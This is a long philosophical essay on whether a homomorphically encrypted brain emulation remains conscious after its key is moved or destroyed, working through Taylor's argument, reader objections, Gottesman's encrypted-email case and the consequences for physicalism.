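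Taylor is also mainly concerned with beliefs. She sets aside whether two minds that function alike could see different colours, because the difference would not affect what they believe. Someone who thinks a system can have beliefs without feeling anything could accept all five steps as she intends them and still doubt that the encrypted woman's tooth hurts. The steps can answer Aaronson's question only if they work for pain as well as belief.

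### Encryption as one more layer

Computers run many programs through layers of translation. A virtual machine, for example, is a program that imitates a whole computer, so that one operating system can run inside another. Someone who thinks an emulation is conscious will presumably think it remains conscious inside a virtual machine. Taylor sees no reason to treat encryption differently when the key is at hand, since anyone nearby can read everything the program does.

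She imagines a firm that encrypts the brain emulations it employs and decrypts the results of their work, hoping to get the work done without anyone experiencing it. The work might include writing papers about consciousness. If encryption removed experience, the firm would get everything a conscious worker produces without having altered the worker's mind. Taylor calls this getting "something from nothing".

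The same results do not always require the same experience. A recording of the worker's day would also contain the finished papers, and a giant lookup table would produce them on request. The encrypted machine differs from both because it computes each brain state from the previous one, including states that nobody has computed before. If we encrypted the emulation one neuron at a time, as in Chalmers's replacement argument, and kept the key at hand, the worker would never report a change.

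There is a gap between steps 5 and 7, however. Step 5 is the claim that a physical computer running some program can be conscious, and Taylor says she does not need the stronger claim that the algorithm itself makes it conscious. A supporter of IIT could accept step 5 for a chip wired like a brain but reject step 7, because calculating on ciphertexts requires different circuits. Taylor calls the view that computers can be conscious but encrypted ones cannot "picky quasi-functionalism", but it need not be arbitrary. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish at least five kinds of functionalism, which differ over the level of organisation that matters for consciousness, and a functionalist could choose a level that encryption disrupts.

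A picky functionalist who thinks the plain emulation is conscious but the encrypted one isn't has to name something that the plain emulation's simulated neurons have and the encrypted ones lack. This is easier for the brain-like chip than for an ordinary computer. On an ordinary computer, encryption makes the numbers longer and the calculations more complicated, but the same kind of processor still does them.

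### Whether the encrypted machine runs the brain's program

One way to look for such a difference is to apply the conditions on implementation. In the integer scheme, each bit of the emulation has its own ciphertext, which can occupy its own region of memory. Decryption pairs the machine's states with the program's states, so each number counts as the bit it decrypts to.

Chalmers requires the regions to affect one another according to the program's rules, whatever the inputs. With the key 1001, both 5012 and 3006 are encryptions of 1. If the machine adds either of them to 7012, which also encrypts 1, the sum decrypts to 0. If it multiplies either of them by 7012, the product decrypts to 1. The same holds for any other encryption of 1 if its noise is small enough. If one bit of the emulation records whether the dentist has numbed the tooth, adding 1 to its ciphertext flips the bit, and the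 encrypted toothache subsides as it would in the plain emulation. This fails if the noise gets too large, but ordinary circuits also fail if their voltages are not clearly high or low.

To hide the brain's wiring, the machine can treat every pair of neurons as a possible connection. It then multiplies most signals by an encrypted zero and adds the product to the receiving neuron's total, which changes the total's ciphertext but not the number it encrypts. As a result, each region of the machine physically affects every other region, even though each simulated neuron affects only the few it is connected to. Chalmers's conditions still hold, because they concern the states after translation. A theory about the physical interactions themselves would describe the plain and encrypted machines very differently.

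The translation also stays within the limit on computing, because decryption is easy with the key. A comment on *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* explains why an observer without the key could not discover the translation by studying the machine. They could easily describe how the computer works physically, but to understand an unfamiliar brain they would also want to see how what it senses relates to what it does, and when it returns to a similar state, both of which encryption hides.

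Kanai and Ma give the strictest account. They require the grouping of physical states to belong to the system rather than to an observer's code. Physical processes must carry the system from one group to the next, interventions must change these transitions lawfully, and renaming the variables must make no difference. The present group and the input must also determine the next group. The encrypted machine meets these requirements as long as the noise stays small. It also meets their demand for active parts more easily than a plain emulation that skips silent neurons.

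Kanai and Ma also require each group to differ from the others in its causal role, which is harder to assess. The numbers 5012 and 7012 belong to the same group, while 5013 belongs to a different one. A number's group affects which groups later numbers fall into, but no efficient test of the hardware reveals any of this without the key. Kanai and Ma define a state's role partly by what one could read from the system's parts, and they allow only readings that belong to the system's own organisation. If decryption counts as such a reading, the encrypted machine passes. If it doesn't, the groups may exist only in the interpretation of the person who made the key. Kanai and Ma's own test favours the machine, because they say an observer's code may stop working when someone disturbs the system, and decryption keeps working.

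| What running the brain's program requires | Key at hand | Key destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Any pairing of states | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Chalmers's conditions | Satisfied if each bit has its own ciphertext | The same |
| A translation that needs little computing to use | Satisfied | Satisfied, because the same translation still fits |
| Kanai and Ma's conditions | Satisfied if decryption counts as reading the machine's own states | The same, but the doubt about decryption is harder to answer |
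| A translation that someone can feasibly find | Satisfied | Not satisfied |

What happens to the key clearly matters only if consciousness requires a translation that someone can find. People who lived before neuroscience felt toothaches although no one could translate their brain activity, and this already counts against that requirement.

### Broadcasting and self-awareness under encryption

When information about a tomato wins the competition for the encrypted emulation's global workspace, the machine uses the ciphertexts that encode it to calculate the next encrypted states of the systems for speech, memory and planning. If someone changed the ciphertexts so that information about the dentist won instead, the encrypted speech system would begin a different sentence. The information is available in the sense that matters to the theory, because all the systems use the same key. If engineers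 put the speech system under a different key and provided no way to convert between the two, the broadcast would not reach it.

The encrypted hardware performs the same number of operations whether or not the emulated woman notices the tomato, so an observer would not see Dehaene's sudden burst of activity in it. An observer wouldn't see one in a plain emulation that updates every neuron at each step either. In both machines, the burst consists of more simulated neurons firing. A workspace theorist who counts this as the burst in the plain emulation has no new reason to reject it in the encrypted one.

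Higher-order theories require a state that represents another of the woman's mental states. When the encrypted pain stops, so does the encrypted thought "I am in pain", because the machine calculates the thought from the pain. If this dependence makes it a thought about the pain in the plain emulation, it does so under encryption too. Neither theory, as usually stated, requires that anyone outside the system can identify the broadcast or the thought.

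### Moving the key

Step 8 has the same form as the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, which would imply that a single remaining grain is a heap. It isn't, so changes that are negligible at each step can add up to a large one, and a light year contains nearly 10¹⁸ steps of one centimetre.

The comparison shows that the small steps alone don't establish the argument's conclusion. Suppose someone thinks an encrypted emulation is conscious only if its key is within reach. Moving the key one centimetre never seems to put it out of reach, but a key a light year away is certainly out of reach. This person can say that consciousness becomes indeterminate as the key moves farther away, just as Mogensen says it does when chips replace neurons.

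Taylor has a better reason. Suppose the machine completes its run while the key is far away, and someone then brings the key back and decrypts the results. The results are the same, for every neuron, as they would have been if the key had stayed on the desk. Moving the key changes nothing in the machine, whereas taking grains from a heap changes what the heap is made of. Whether or not that shows that distance is irrelevant, dividing the journey into centimetres adds nothing to the argument, because moving the key a whole light year at once also leaves the machine unchanged.

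Taylor limits the distance to a light year so that somebody could still fetch the key. Drucker's galaxy would be much further away. Because the universe is expanding, a key could drift so far that nothing could ever bring it back, although it would still exist. If consciousness required a retrievable key, the emulated woman's toothache would end when the key became irretrievable, and nobody near the machine could tell when that happened.

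### Destroying the key

Step 9 concerns only the readable copies of the secret key. Erasing the evaluation key too would soon ruin the emulation, much as a power cut would. Burning the last readable copy of the secret key makes the key infeasible to find, but the machine's data still determine it.

Taylor defends step 9 by appealing to locality. If the loss of a distant key changed the emulation's behaviour, someone could use it to send a signal faster than light, which physics forbids. If it changed the emulation's experience without changing its behaviour, the machine would do everything a conscious one does, and nothing nearby would explain why it lacked experience.

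The ban on faster-than-light signals doesn't rule out every kind of dependence on distant things. If a woman on Earth has a husband who dies a light year away, she becomes a widow when he dies, even though the news takes a year to reach her. No signal is needed, because being a widow is a relation to someone else. Someone could claim that an encrypted emulation's being conscious is likewise partly a relation to its key.

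This comparison is much less convincing for pain than for marriage. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which moment on Earth coincides with an event a light year away, and their answers can differ by almost two years. Aaronson raises a similar difficulty about someone who agrees to die only after a copy of them is running on Mars, where it is unclear whose clock decides the order. The exact moment the woman became a widow matters little. But if her emulation's pain stopped when the key was destroyed, then for up to two years, whether her tooth hurt would depend on how fast an observer was moving. One could avoid this by saying that the pain stops when light from the destruction reaches the machine, but it is hard to see why that light should matter if it has no effect on the program.

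Relations to distant things more plausibly affect beliefs, which are Taylor's main subject. On a view like Dretske's, two emulations in the same state could have beliefs about different things because of their different links to the world. But the emulated woman's links to tomatoes run through the brain the technicians scanned and the world she now lives in, not through the secret key, so even this view gives the key no special role.

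Taylor also considers what would happen if someone later guessed the destroyed key. If consciousness depended on the key, it would stop when the key was destroyed and return when someone guessed it. Searching for the key takes real computing, but this probably does not produce the experience, because a search through numbers is nothing like the working of a brain and would reveal a year of simulated life that the machine had already computed.

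A story in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a 2014 online discussion of Aaronson's talk, distinguishes losing evidence of consciousness from losing consciousness. Bob wears the key to an encrypted emulation called Alice, and Debra wears the key to another called Charlie. The emulations have the same architecture, and both are trying to work out whether they are conscious. Charlie produces a new and convincing proof that he is. Bob gets water on his key, so Alice's answer comes out as gibberish, and he decides to shut her down. Debra objects that an accident in a bathroom can't have made Alice unconscious. Bob eventually agrees that Alice has lost only the ability to prove that she is conscious.

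No such proof exists outside the story. Even so, losing the key makes it harder for Bob to learn what Alice is doing without giving him any new reason to think she has stopped.

### Whether a mind needs a reader

Some people would reject this distinction because they think being interpretable is part of having a mind. *From Maps to Metabolism* describes an account of this kind for computation, published by Spencer and colleagues in 2013, on which a system computes only under an observer's interpretation. If minds also require an interpretation, an encrypted machine that nobody can interpret has no mind.

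The view's consequences depend heavily on whether an interpretation only has to be possible or someone must be able to carry it out. *The Cacophony Hypothesis* requires only that it be possible. It counts something as a simulation if suitable mathematical proofs about the simulated system exist, whether or not anyone can write them. A simulation in an unfamiliar programming language still counts, and so does an encrypted one without its key. On this version, destroying every copy of the key makes no difference, because the number that decrypts the machine's states still exists.

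If an actual person must be able to read the states, the encrypted woman stops having a mind when the last person who knows the key dies. This version also has trouble with ordinary brains, because nobody can yet read most of a person's thoughts from their neurons, and people who dream alone and forget the dream have had experiences that no one interpreted. A defender can reply that a waking person speaks and moves, which gives others something to interpret. That does distinguish the person from an encrypted emulation cut off from the outside world. But requiring such behavior would also exclude an unencrypted emulation in a locked room with no screen, so the objection would be to isolation rather than encryption.

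The woman also interprets herself, since she takes her own groans as signs of pain and expects the dentist in her simulated world to do the same. The machine calculates these interpretations as it calculates everything else. Someone who says they don't count because she isn't a real observer is assuming that she has no mind, which is the point in dispute.

### A computation started from random data

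In the hardest version, nobody ever made a key. Taylor imagines that the machine's starting data are random and happen to match what an engineer would have produced by choosing a key and encrypting a brain state. The machine is then physically identical to one whose key somebody made and destroyed long ago. Taylor uses this case to argue that experience depends on the present and recent past, not directly on how the data came about. If the two machines are now identical and will behave identically, a difference in experience would have to come from events that left no trace.

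The luck required is enormous. In the integer scheme, the public data include a list of near-multiples of the secret key. With the key 1001, a random whole number lies within 7 of a multiple about 1.5% of the time, so the probability that ten random numbers all do is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. If keys have a realistic length of 16,384 binary digits, the chance that any key has multiples close enough to even two random numbers is less than 1 in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. One of Taylor's readers compared such cases to a universe with a giant pink elephant in every room that nobody happens to notice, and gave them little weight. Taylor conceded that the case was somewhat suspect. She uses it only as extra support for the idea that people have access to the distant past only through what it has left behind.

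Someone who thinks history matters to experience would treat the two machines differently. Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, consider the possibility that the way a ciphertext was produced affects the experience that results from running it. They object that a random number generator might have produced the same ciphertext, so it would be completely unclear which copy gave the intended experience. This overstates the difficulty, because an engineer who has just encrypted a brain state knows where the file came from. Taylor's objection, that such a history makes no difference to anything the machine does, is stronger. Belief might still depend on history, in which case the woman in the random machine has no beliefs about real tomatoes because she has never had any connection with one. It is much less plausible that feeling a toothache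 also depends on history.

Taylor's lucky machine differs from one that runs on any random data. A participant in the 2014 discussion pointed out that allowing the second kind has an absurd consequence. If a machine could keep running an encrypted emulation without a matching public key, each possible secret key of N bits might reveal a different valid history. A single run would then contain 2^N lives for about N units of work, or 3.4 × 10³⁸ lives if N = 128.

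The known schemes do not allow this, because the public data must fit the secret key for the calculation to continue. Counting also works against it. Suppose that, to be a working brain state, a pattern of bits must have particular values in just 1,000 places. A random pattern then qualifies with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If each of the 2¹²⁸ keys turned the machine's data into a different random pattern, the expected number of keys that revealed a brain would be

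2¹²⁸ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁷²

or practically zero. Taylor makes the same point less formally when she says that almost all short keys would decrypt the data to noise.

The calculation depends on the key being much shorter than the data. If the key could be as long as the data, there would be a key to turn any string of bits into any brain state, and a reader of Taylor's post asked whether every string therefore encodes every possible mind. But such a key contains as much information as the brain state it reveals, and anyone using it to follow the brain from one step to the next would have to build all the later states into the translation as well. The claim that a rock runs every program has the same flaw, and the limit on how much work the translation can do rules out both.

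*Can computers think?* suggests that a short translation may not be enough to single out one program. It argues that one run of a computer carries out many equally valid computations, depending on the convention for reading its states. Its example is a program that computes the result for one input and then decodes it into the results for all the others. If the decoding has to redo the work for each input, the limit on translation excludes these extra computations too. If it doesn't, a functionalist can't appeal to an engineer's intentions to choose between the computations in the random machine, which had no engineer. The choice would have to depend on how the machine's parts affect one another, and they do so in the same way whether someone chose the key or the data arose by chance.

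## Whether the physical facts settle what an encrypted mind experiences

If an encrypted emulation keeps having experiences after its owner destroys the key, there are facts about those experiences that nobody can feasibly work out from the machine. Taylor thinks this probably means there is more to reality than physics. A simpler case, about a woman who wants to read encrypted emails, shows why the idea is tempting.

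### Alice and the encrypted emails

In 2022 Aaronson, in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, described a thought experiment by the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has the public key to the emails, which lets anyone encrypt new data, but she doesn't have the secret key. So she does the following:

1. She uploads her brain into an ordinary computer, which destroys the original.
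2. She encrypts the emulation with the public key.
3. The computer runs the encrypted emulation on the encrypted emails, going through the steps of Alice reading them.

The machine calculates her next brain state from her present one and the text in front of her, all in encrypted form. If encrypted emulations are conscious, she experiences reading the emails in plain English. But whatever she says about them is encrypted too, and decoding it would take as long as breaking the encryption.

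This seems to conflict with the Quantum Extended Church–Turing Thesis, the claim that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate everything in nature. If the encryption resists quantum computers, no efficient computation can recover the emails, yet Alice apparently learns what they say in a few simulated minutes.

Gottesman devised the case as a parallel to one by the physicist Leonard Susskind, in which an observer enters a black hole simulated on a quantum computer. Inside, she sees the answer to a question that seems exponentially hard to answer from the computer's state. Aaronson suspects that few people would think the email case really challenges the thesis, and argues that they should then say the same about the simulated black hole. Susskind agreed that neither case violates the thesis if it is formulated correctly.

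The thesis concerns results that an experimenter can observe. From outside, Alice's computer carries out a long but ordinary calculation, which another computer could repeat. Aaronson remarks that if a simulated Mars rover had gone in instead of Alice, nobody would be tempted to think it had broken the thesis. The temptation comes from taking Alice's point of view. That raises the question of which physical systems count as Alice, which he regards as philosophy of mind rather than physics. Gottesman made a similar point in the discussion that followed. He said the hard problem is decrypting information about the message, which is normally the same as learning information about it, but not in this case.

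The equation for homomorphic encryption shows how. Let m be the text of the emails and let Alice(m) be the state of her emulation after reading them. Then

Dec(Eval(Alice, Enc(m))) = Alice(m)

Alice goes through the same simulated brain states as she would if somebody had handed her a readable copy of the email, which would be easy to read. She never works out the plaintext from the ciphertext, which is the task that cryptographers believe to be hard.

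The physicist Matt Leifer asked what would happen if everyone who wanted to know the answer were encrypted along with Alice, so that she could tell them. Aaronson thought this might depend on whether there is any consciousness inside the encryption, while Gottesman thought the thesis would be safe either way. The equation supports Gottesman, because the encrypted people would still be doing easy things with readable text. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, said that Alice would experience nothing unless she knew the secret key.

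### From physics to mind

Steps 5 to 9 of Taylor's argument lead to the conclusion that an encrypted emulation is conscious even if nobody has the key. The last two steps are about what follows from that, and they use some notation from the beginning of her argument. Taylor writes P for the set of possible physical states of the universe and M for the set of possible states of all the minds in it, mainly their beliefs. R is the set of possible states of reality as a whole. It may include facts that no physicist could discover from inside the universe, such as that the universe is a simulation on somebody's computer. Two functions connect these sets:

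f: R → P  g: R → M

Given a complete state of reality, f picks out the physical facts and g picks out the mental ones. Because Taylor assumes that each physical state comes with exactly one mental state, there is also a third function, h, that goes directly from physics to mind:

h: P → M, with h(f(r)) = g(r) for every state of reality r

Suppose r is a state in which an encrypted woman has a toothache. Then f(r) includes the electric charges in the computer's memory, g(r) includes her belief that her tooth hurts, and h maps the charges to the belief.

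In step 10, Taylor argues that the woman knows things, starting with what she is experiencing, that no efficient calculation could extract from the physical state of the world. It follows that there is no efficient method for calculating h, because an observer could use one to read her thoughts from the machine, which would break the encryption. Taylor summarises this as mind exceeding physics "epistemically", meaning in what one can know.

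A reader of Taylor's post found a gap in this argument. On interpretations of quantum mechanics in which information is never destroyed, burning a key only scatters its information into heat and light. Someone who knew the complete state of the universe could then calculate backwards to a time when the key was intact, and could do so efficiently if quantum computers can efficiently simulate nature. Taylor replied that the heat might have travelled far away or fallen into a black hole, and that such distant things shouldn't affect the woman's mind anyway. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows her claim to say only that no one can efficiently interpret the physical state of the machine and its surroundings, rather than the state of the whole universe.

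### Three ways out

In step 11, Taylor asks whether g, which starts from all the facts about reality, can at least be computed efficiently. She distinguishes what a computer in our universe could compute efficiently from what reality itself could, in case our universe depends on something more powerful. This gives three possibilities.

| Way out | Is there an efficient method for g? | What it means |
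|---|---|---|
| Mind exceeds reality | No, even with all the computing power there is in reality | A being who knew every fact about reality still could not feasibly work out what encrypted minds experience |
| Reality computes more than physics | Yes, but it needs more power than a quantum computer has | Our universe depends on something that can solve problems no machine inside it can |
| Reality contains more information than physics | Yes, and a quantum computer could carry it out if it had the extra information | Some real facts are missing from the physical description, perhaps facts about large-scale patterns such as minds |

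Taylor uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, to show that reality could compute more than physics. Creatures living in such a grid might protect their messages with RSA, an older encryption method that their computers could not break. Someone running the grid in our universe could read the messages with a quantum computer. Perhaps the encrypted woman's thoughts are similarly easy to read for whatever underlies our universe.

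Taylor illustrates the extra information with HashLife, a program that runs the Game of Life quickly by storing large patterns of cells along with what they turn into. The individual cells still follow the same rules, but the program also records the patterns they form. Reality might likewise contain high-level facts as well as microscopic ones. She calls this a loose analogy.

She finds the view that mind exceeds reality the least intuitive. It seems to her that producing the woman's experience would require an extra computation, which would have nowhere in reality to happen. She thinks extra computing power has the fewest conceptual problems, but finds it puzzling that, on this view, we are in a universe limited to quantum computing. She enjoys the idea of extra information, and in the discussion she called it reasonably likely. Her main working assumption is that one of these last two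 views is true, though she thinks it would be dogmatic to be confident in either.

She is moderately confident in the whole argument, and begins her conclusion by saying that she doesn't know what to think. She is fairly sure that digital computers can be conscious, and thinks that an encrypted computation with no key anywhere "is probably conscious".

Taylor says that if reality exceeds physics in either way, strict physicalism is false. By strict physicalism she means that R and P are the same, or at least match exactly. A strict physicalist has no reason to distinguish g from h, so if there is no efficient method for h, there is none for g either. Strict physicalists who accept her first ten steps therefore have to say that mind exceeds reality, and the important question is how serious a problem that is for their view.

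### Fixing a fact and computing it

The physical state of the machine can settle what the woman experiences even if nobody has a quick way to work it out. Someone with unlimited time could find the key by trying every possibility, decrypt the memory and read the state of her simulated brain. The search would take far longer than the age of the universe, but it would finish, and it would give the same result for any two machines in the same physical state. This assumes that someone who can read her simulated brain can tell what she experiences, but we would have to assume the same about an unencrypted emulation.

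If the woman had a toothache in one machine and was enjoying a swim in another, the two machines' memories would decrypt differently, so they would have to be in different physical states. Supervenience requires only this, and doesn't limit how long the calculation may take. Taylor herself says when she introduces h that it may not be efficiently computable.

The name "mind exceeds reality" is therefore misleading, because reality still fixes every fact about every mind on this view. As far as minds are concerned, all three ways out are compatible with ordinary physicalism, which only requires the physical facts to fix the rest. Taylor says that a calculator without limits could reconstruct even the extra information from the microscopic facts, so it would be extra only to someone with limited time. This doesn't prove that physicalism is true, since dualists such as Chalmers also accept that,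 given the laws of nature, physical states fix experiences.

An outside observer can also write a program that examines a readable brain state and outputs 1 if the person has a toothache and 0 if not, then run it on the encrypted brain. The machine efficiently produces an encryption of the right answer. The only step the observer can't carry out is decrypting that bit.

A reader of Taylor's post suggested that an omniscient observer could do what Gottesman's Alice does, by putting an encrypted copy of themselves into the machine to look at the other mind from inside. If there were many encrypted minds with different keys, the observer would need a layer of encryption for each. Taylor at first thought the observer would need the secret key, but the reader explained that the public key is enough. The reader later worried that an observer might find only the evaluation key in the machine and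 be unable to derive the public key from it.

This worry disappears in the integer scheme, where a ciphertext has the form m + 2r + pq. If r and q are both zero, the ciphertext is just m, so the plain digits 0 and 1 count as encryptions of themselves under every key. The observer can therefore put in a readable copy of their own brain, and the machine can compute on it together with the woman's encrypted one. If encrypted minds are conscious, an observer willing to stay inside the encryption can efficiently learn what the woman is experiencing, but can't tell anyone outside.

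J Bostock, commenting on Taylor's post, found the option that mind exceeds reality the most intuitive of the three, and saw no reason why a being who knew the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. Taylor answered that in this option the being knows everything about reality, not only the physics, which raises the question of whether the woman's thoughts are in reality at all. But they are in the machine in encrypted form, and knowing every fact about the machine in one notation doesn't make it quick to translate those facts into another.

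### Rainbows, payrolls and a robot

A reader of Taylor's post objects that her reasoning would also put rainbows, the weather, living cells and the economy beyond physics. The state of the air, water droplets and light fixes how a rainbow looks to someone, and that person knows how it looks simply by looking. The reader claims that even Laplace's demon, an imaginary being who knows the state of every particle, could not in general use a quantum computer to compute this appearance efficiently. Yet nobody concludes that rainbows go beyond physics.

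Taylor doubts that the rainbow is hard to compute, since nothing about it is encrypted. She usefully points out that in turbulence, it is hard to predict where the eddies in a stream will be later, but fairly easy to tell where they are now from the present positions of the molecules. She is probably right about the rainbow too. Raindrops send light back most strongly at about 42 degrees from the point opposite the Sun, so the demon could calculate where the arc appears. What happens next in the observer's brain is complicated, but there is no sign that working it out is as hard as breaking a cipher.

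The objection works better with a different example. Suppose a company encrypts its payroll, has a computer add up the encrypted salaries, and then loses the key. The physical state of the computer fixes the total, but nobody can feasibly find it. It would be strange to conclude that payrolls are not physical. Taylor more or less accepts the comparison, because she says that facts about any homomorphic computation, mental or not, are beyond physics in her sense. She adds that one could deny that such a non-mental fact is real at present, but that it is harder to deny the reality of what a mind is aware of.

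Taylor doesn't think being hard to compute is enough by itself. Chaitin's omega is a number whose digits no program can calculate beyond a certain point. If a table has n atoms, the nth digit of omega is trivially a fact about the table, and it's no mystery that this fact is uncomputable. She is impressed only by facts that somebody observes even though they are infeasible to compute.

Adele Lopez's example shows that this combination is not specific to experience. Lopez, another commenter on Taylor's post, replaces the woman with a simulated robot that has sensors and some basic logic, so that it "knows" where the walls of its simulated room are. If the engineers encrypt the simulation and destroy the key, the robot still registers the walls, but no outsider can efficiently find out where they are. The robot's knowledge consists of encrypted numbers that depend on other encrypted numbers,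 all of them in the machine. The example doesn't require the robot to feel anything. Taylor replied that she is mainly talking about beliefs, and uses the word "consciousness" because earlier discussions did. But if her argument applies equally to a robot without experiences, it cannot show that experience in particular goes beyond physics.

Lopez also doubted that there is a single correct h. There are many ways to match physical states with the robot's sensor readings, and Lopez would choose the one with the shortest description. Taylor answered that she assumes a correct function exists, but not that anyone knows it. Choosing the shortest description would not make h efficient, because an instruction to try every key is shorter than a description that includes the key but takes far longer to carry out.

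### Where the computing happens

When another reader asked why efficiency should matter so much, Taylor appealed to the speed prior, a rule that assigns higher probability to explanations on which the data would be quick to compute. She reasoned that her own experiences come from some process, and that by the speed prior this process is probably fairly efficient. She compared the case with bitcoin mining, where computers make an enormous number of guesses to find a number that passes a test. Anyone who sees the winning number can infer that the guessing happened somewhere. If getting from the encrypted machine to the woman's experience takes a huge computation, one should likewise be able to say where that computation happens.

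However, no step in producing the woman's toothache took a huge computation. Technicians scanned her brain, an engineer chose a key and encrypted the scan, and the machine calculated each state from the one before. Encryption slowed the run only by a fixed factor. The only infeasible task is recovering a readable description from the ciphertexts without the key, and the woman doesn't need such a description to have her toothache. Another of Taylor's readers similarly argued that a brain has its own computing power, and that it seems unnecessary to require more before its experiences count as real.

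The comparison with bitcoin fails for the same reason. An outsider can read a winning number and infer that somebody must have done the guessing, but the encrypted run yields no readable result. If a readable result did appear, the outsider could rightly infer that someone had used the key or done an enormous search.

Taylor concedes to another commenter that some real things cannot be efficiently computed from reality. She still requires beliefs to be efficiently computable because some agent has access to them, which suggests to her that they are "produced somewhere". The encrypted run does produce them, and the agent has access to them because its later states depend on its earlier ones. The speed prior is more of a problem for Taylor's imaginary machine that starts from random data, since no engineer took the quick route of choosing a key and encrypting a brain. But the problem in that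 case is the luck required, and extra computing power in reality would not make such luck any more likely.

### What a type-A physicalist can deny

Type-A physicalists can accept that the encrypted woman knows her tooth hurts but deny that this is a fact the physical facts leave out. On their view, her knowledge consists of an encrypted state of pain leading to an encrypted judgement that she is in pain. A complete physical description of the machine already covers both, although an observer without the key can't pick them out among the machine's numbers.

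An observer could know the charge in every memory cell and still have no idea whether the woman has a toothache or is enjoying a swim. This doesn't contradict the type-A claim that someone who understands all the physical and functional facts has nothing left to learn about experience, because the observer doesn't yet know all the functional facts. For example, they don't know that a certain group of ciphertexts plays the role of pain by making her recoil and call the dentist. They could in principle deduce this from the physical facts by trying every key.

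"Deducible in principle" should mean deducible however much effort it takes. If it meant deducible with feasible effort, as a critic might insist, the truth of type-A physicalism would depend on cryptography. If a mathematician then found a fast way to break lattice encryption, a false theory of consciousness would become true, although nothing about anyone's mind had changed. The critic's reading would also be odd in the debate about Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. She already knows more facts than any real person could learn, and nobody on either side asks how many years she needs to think about them. Chalmers claims that she couldn't deduce what red looks like however long she spent.

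Encryption and experience raise different problems. An observer who finds the key can see that the woman's simulated nerves are firing, that she is holding her jaw and that she can think of nothing else. This settles whether the machine contains a toothache or a swim. A dualist will still ask whether this activity comes with any feeling, as they would about an unencrypted emulation, and the key doesn't help answer that. Before finding the key, the observer could imagine that the ciphertexts stood for a swim, but only as someone can imagine a different answer to a long sum before adding it up. Zombies, if they are conceivable at all, remain conceivable even after the observer has decrypted everything and worked out what it stands for.

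In a later comment on *Celene's thoughts on consciousness*, a writer, evidently Taylor, says that encrypted consciousness is not paradoxical, though she had called it paradoxical in the 2025 discussion. She also argues that type-A physicalism can more easily explain how people know their own conscious states, because it lets us understand how the physical and the mental are linked. If pain just is a state with a certain role, and the woman's judgement responds to states with that role, there is no further step at which her knowledge could go wrong.

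Taylor's argument is stronger against a dualist who thinks, like Chalmers, that special laws of nature connect a system's organisation with experience. As far as anyone knows, a quantum computer can efficiently simulate all the laws of physics. But if a special law gave the encrypted woman a toothache, nobody could efficiently calculate from the machine's state which experience the law produced. The dualist could accept this, since the thesis that nature can be efficiently simulated covers only results an experimenter can observe. Or they could require the special laws to be efficiently computable, like the laws of physics, and conclude that the encrypted woman feels nothing. A type-A physicalist doesn't face this choice, because on their view no additional law has to pick out the woman's brain from the ciphertexts.

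### Knowing the answer to a hard problem

Taylor suggests that an encrypted mind might know its own experiences and also the solution to a hard NP-complete problem, meaning one to which any problem with easily checked solutions can be reduced. Knowing the solution would be more surprising, because anyone can understand mathematics, and the encrypted mind would seem to have computed something that the physical world could not.

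One puzzle is to find, among 1,000 numbers that are each 1,000 binary digits long, a selection that adds up to a given total. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, selections, and no known method can search them in a reasonable time, but checking a proposed selection takes fewer than 1,000 additions. Suppose the encrypted woman knows a selection that works.

The woman can't have found the answer by thinking, unless the puzzle was easy or she was extraordinarily lucky. The encrypted run carries out the same program as an unencrypted one, so if a year of ordinary thought wouldn't solve the puzzle, a year of encrypted thought won't either. Someone must therefore have supplied the answer. An engineer can do this by choosing 500 of the numbers first, adding them up, which takes only 499 additions, and publishing the total as the puzzle. The engineer then writes the selection in the woman's simulated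 notebook before encrypting her. Outsiders cannot feasibly get the answer from the puzzle or the machine, but the engineer already knows it.

Taylor adds that the woman might know the secret key. Nobody would have to write it in her notebook, because a machine that uses bootstrapping with a single key already contains an encrypted copy of it. Someone outside could send that copy to the woman's simulated computer screen without being able to read it, and she would see the digits. Gottesman's Alice could see the key in the same way and then decrypt other people's emails by hand. In both cases the answer came from whoever generated the key. That person chose the key first and calculated the public data from it, which is much easier than calculating the key from the public data.

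A commenter on Aaronson's blog asked whether Bob has solved a problem if Alice spends an exponentially long time finding the best route through all the solar systems in the galaxy and then shows it to him. Aaronson answered that Bob would have the power to solve such problems if he could give Alice any case he liked and quickly get back the best route. The encrypted woman fails this test, because she is no better than anyone else at solving a new puzzle whose answer nobody has put into the machine.

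It is less clear what an observer in Susskind's black hole could learn. Aaronson says that nobody has to have written down the answer in advance, and that whoever prepared the simulated universe may or may not have known it. He leaves open which problems the simulated observer could learn the answers to, and whether these include NP-complete problems. With homomorphic encryption, someone inside can learn whatever a person outside could efficiently work out from the readable data and the secret key, but no more.

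## One ciphertext that decrypts to two different minds

In each encrypted emulation so far, the numbers in memory represented one brain, which one key revealed. Wegloop and Vach describe numbers that decrypt to different things under two keys, although the computer does the same arithmetic whichever key anyone uses afterwards. If a simulated person experiences whatever a real person behaving the same way would, a single run seems to have two incompatible experiences. They conclude that computers can't simulate conscious experience.

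### Two readings of the same numbers

Their scheme is the integer scheme without the noise. The key is a prime number p, and an encryption of the bit x is

c = x + pq

for some whole number q. Dividing c by p leaves x as the remainder. If one chooses q carefully, the same number also leaves 0 or 1 when divided by another prime. Take the keys 101 and 103. The number 5253 is 52 × 101 + 1 and also 51 × 103, so it reads as 1 under the key 101 and as 0 under the key 103. The number 10,404 is 101 × 103 + 1, so it reads as 1 under both.

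| Number | Remainder under key 101 | Remainder under key 103 |
|---|---|---|
| 5253 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,404 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum: 15,657 | 2 | 1 |
| Product: 54,652,212 | 1 | 0 |

The sum and the product decrypt correctly under each key, and the computer can calculate them without having either key. Multiplication gives "and", 1 − x gives "not", and x + y − xy gives "or", so any program can run this way.

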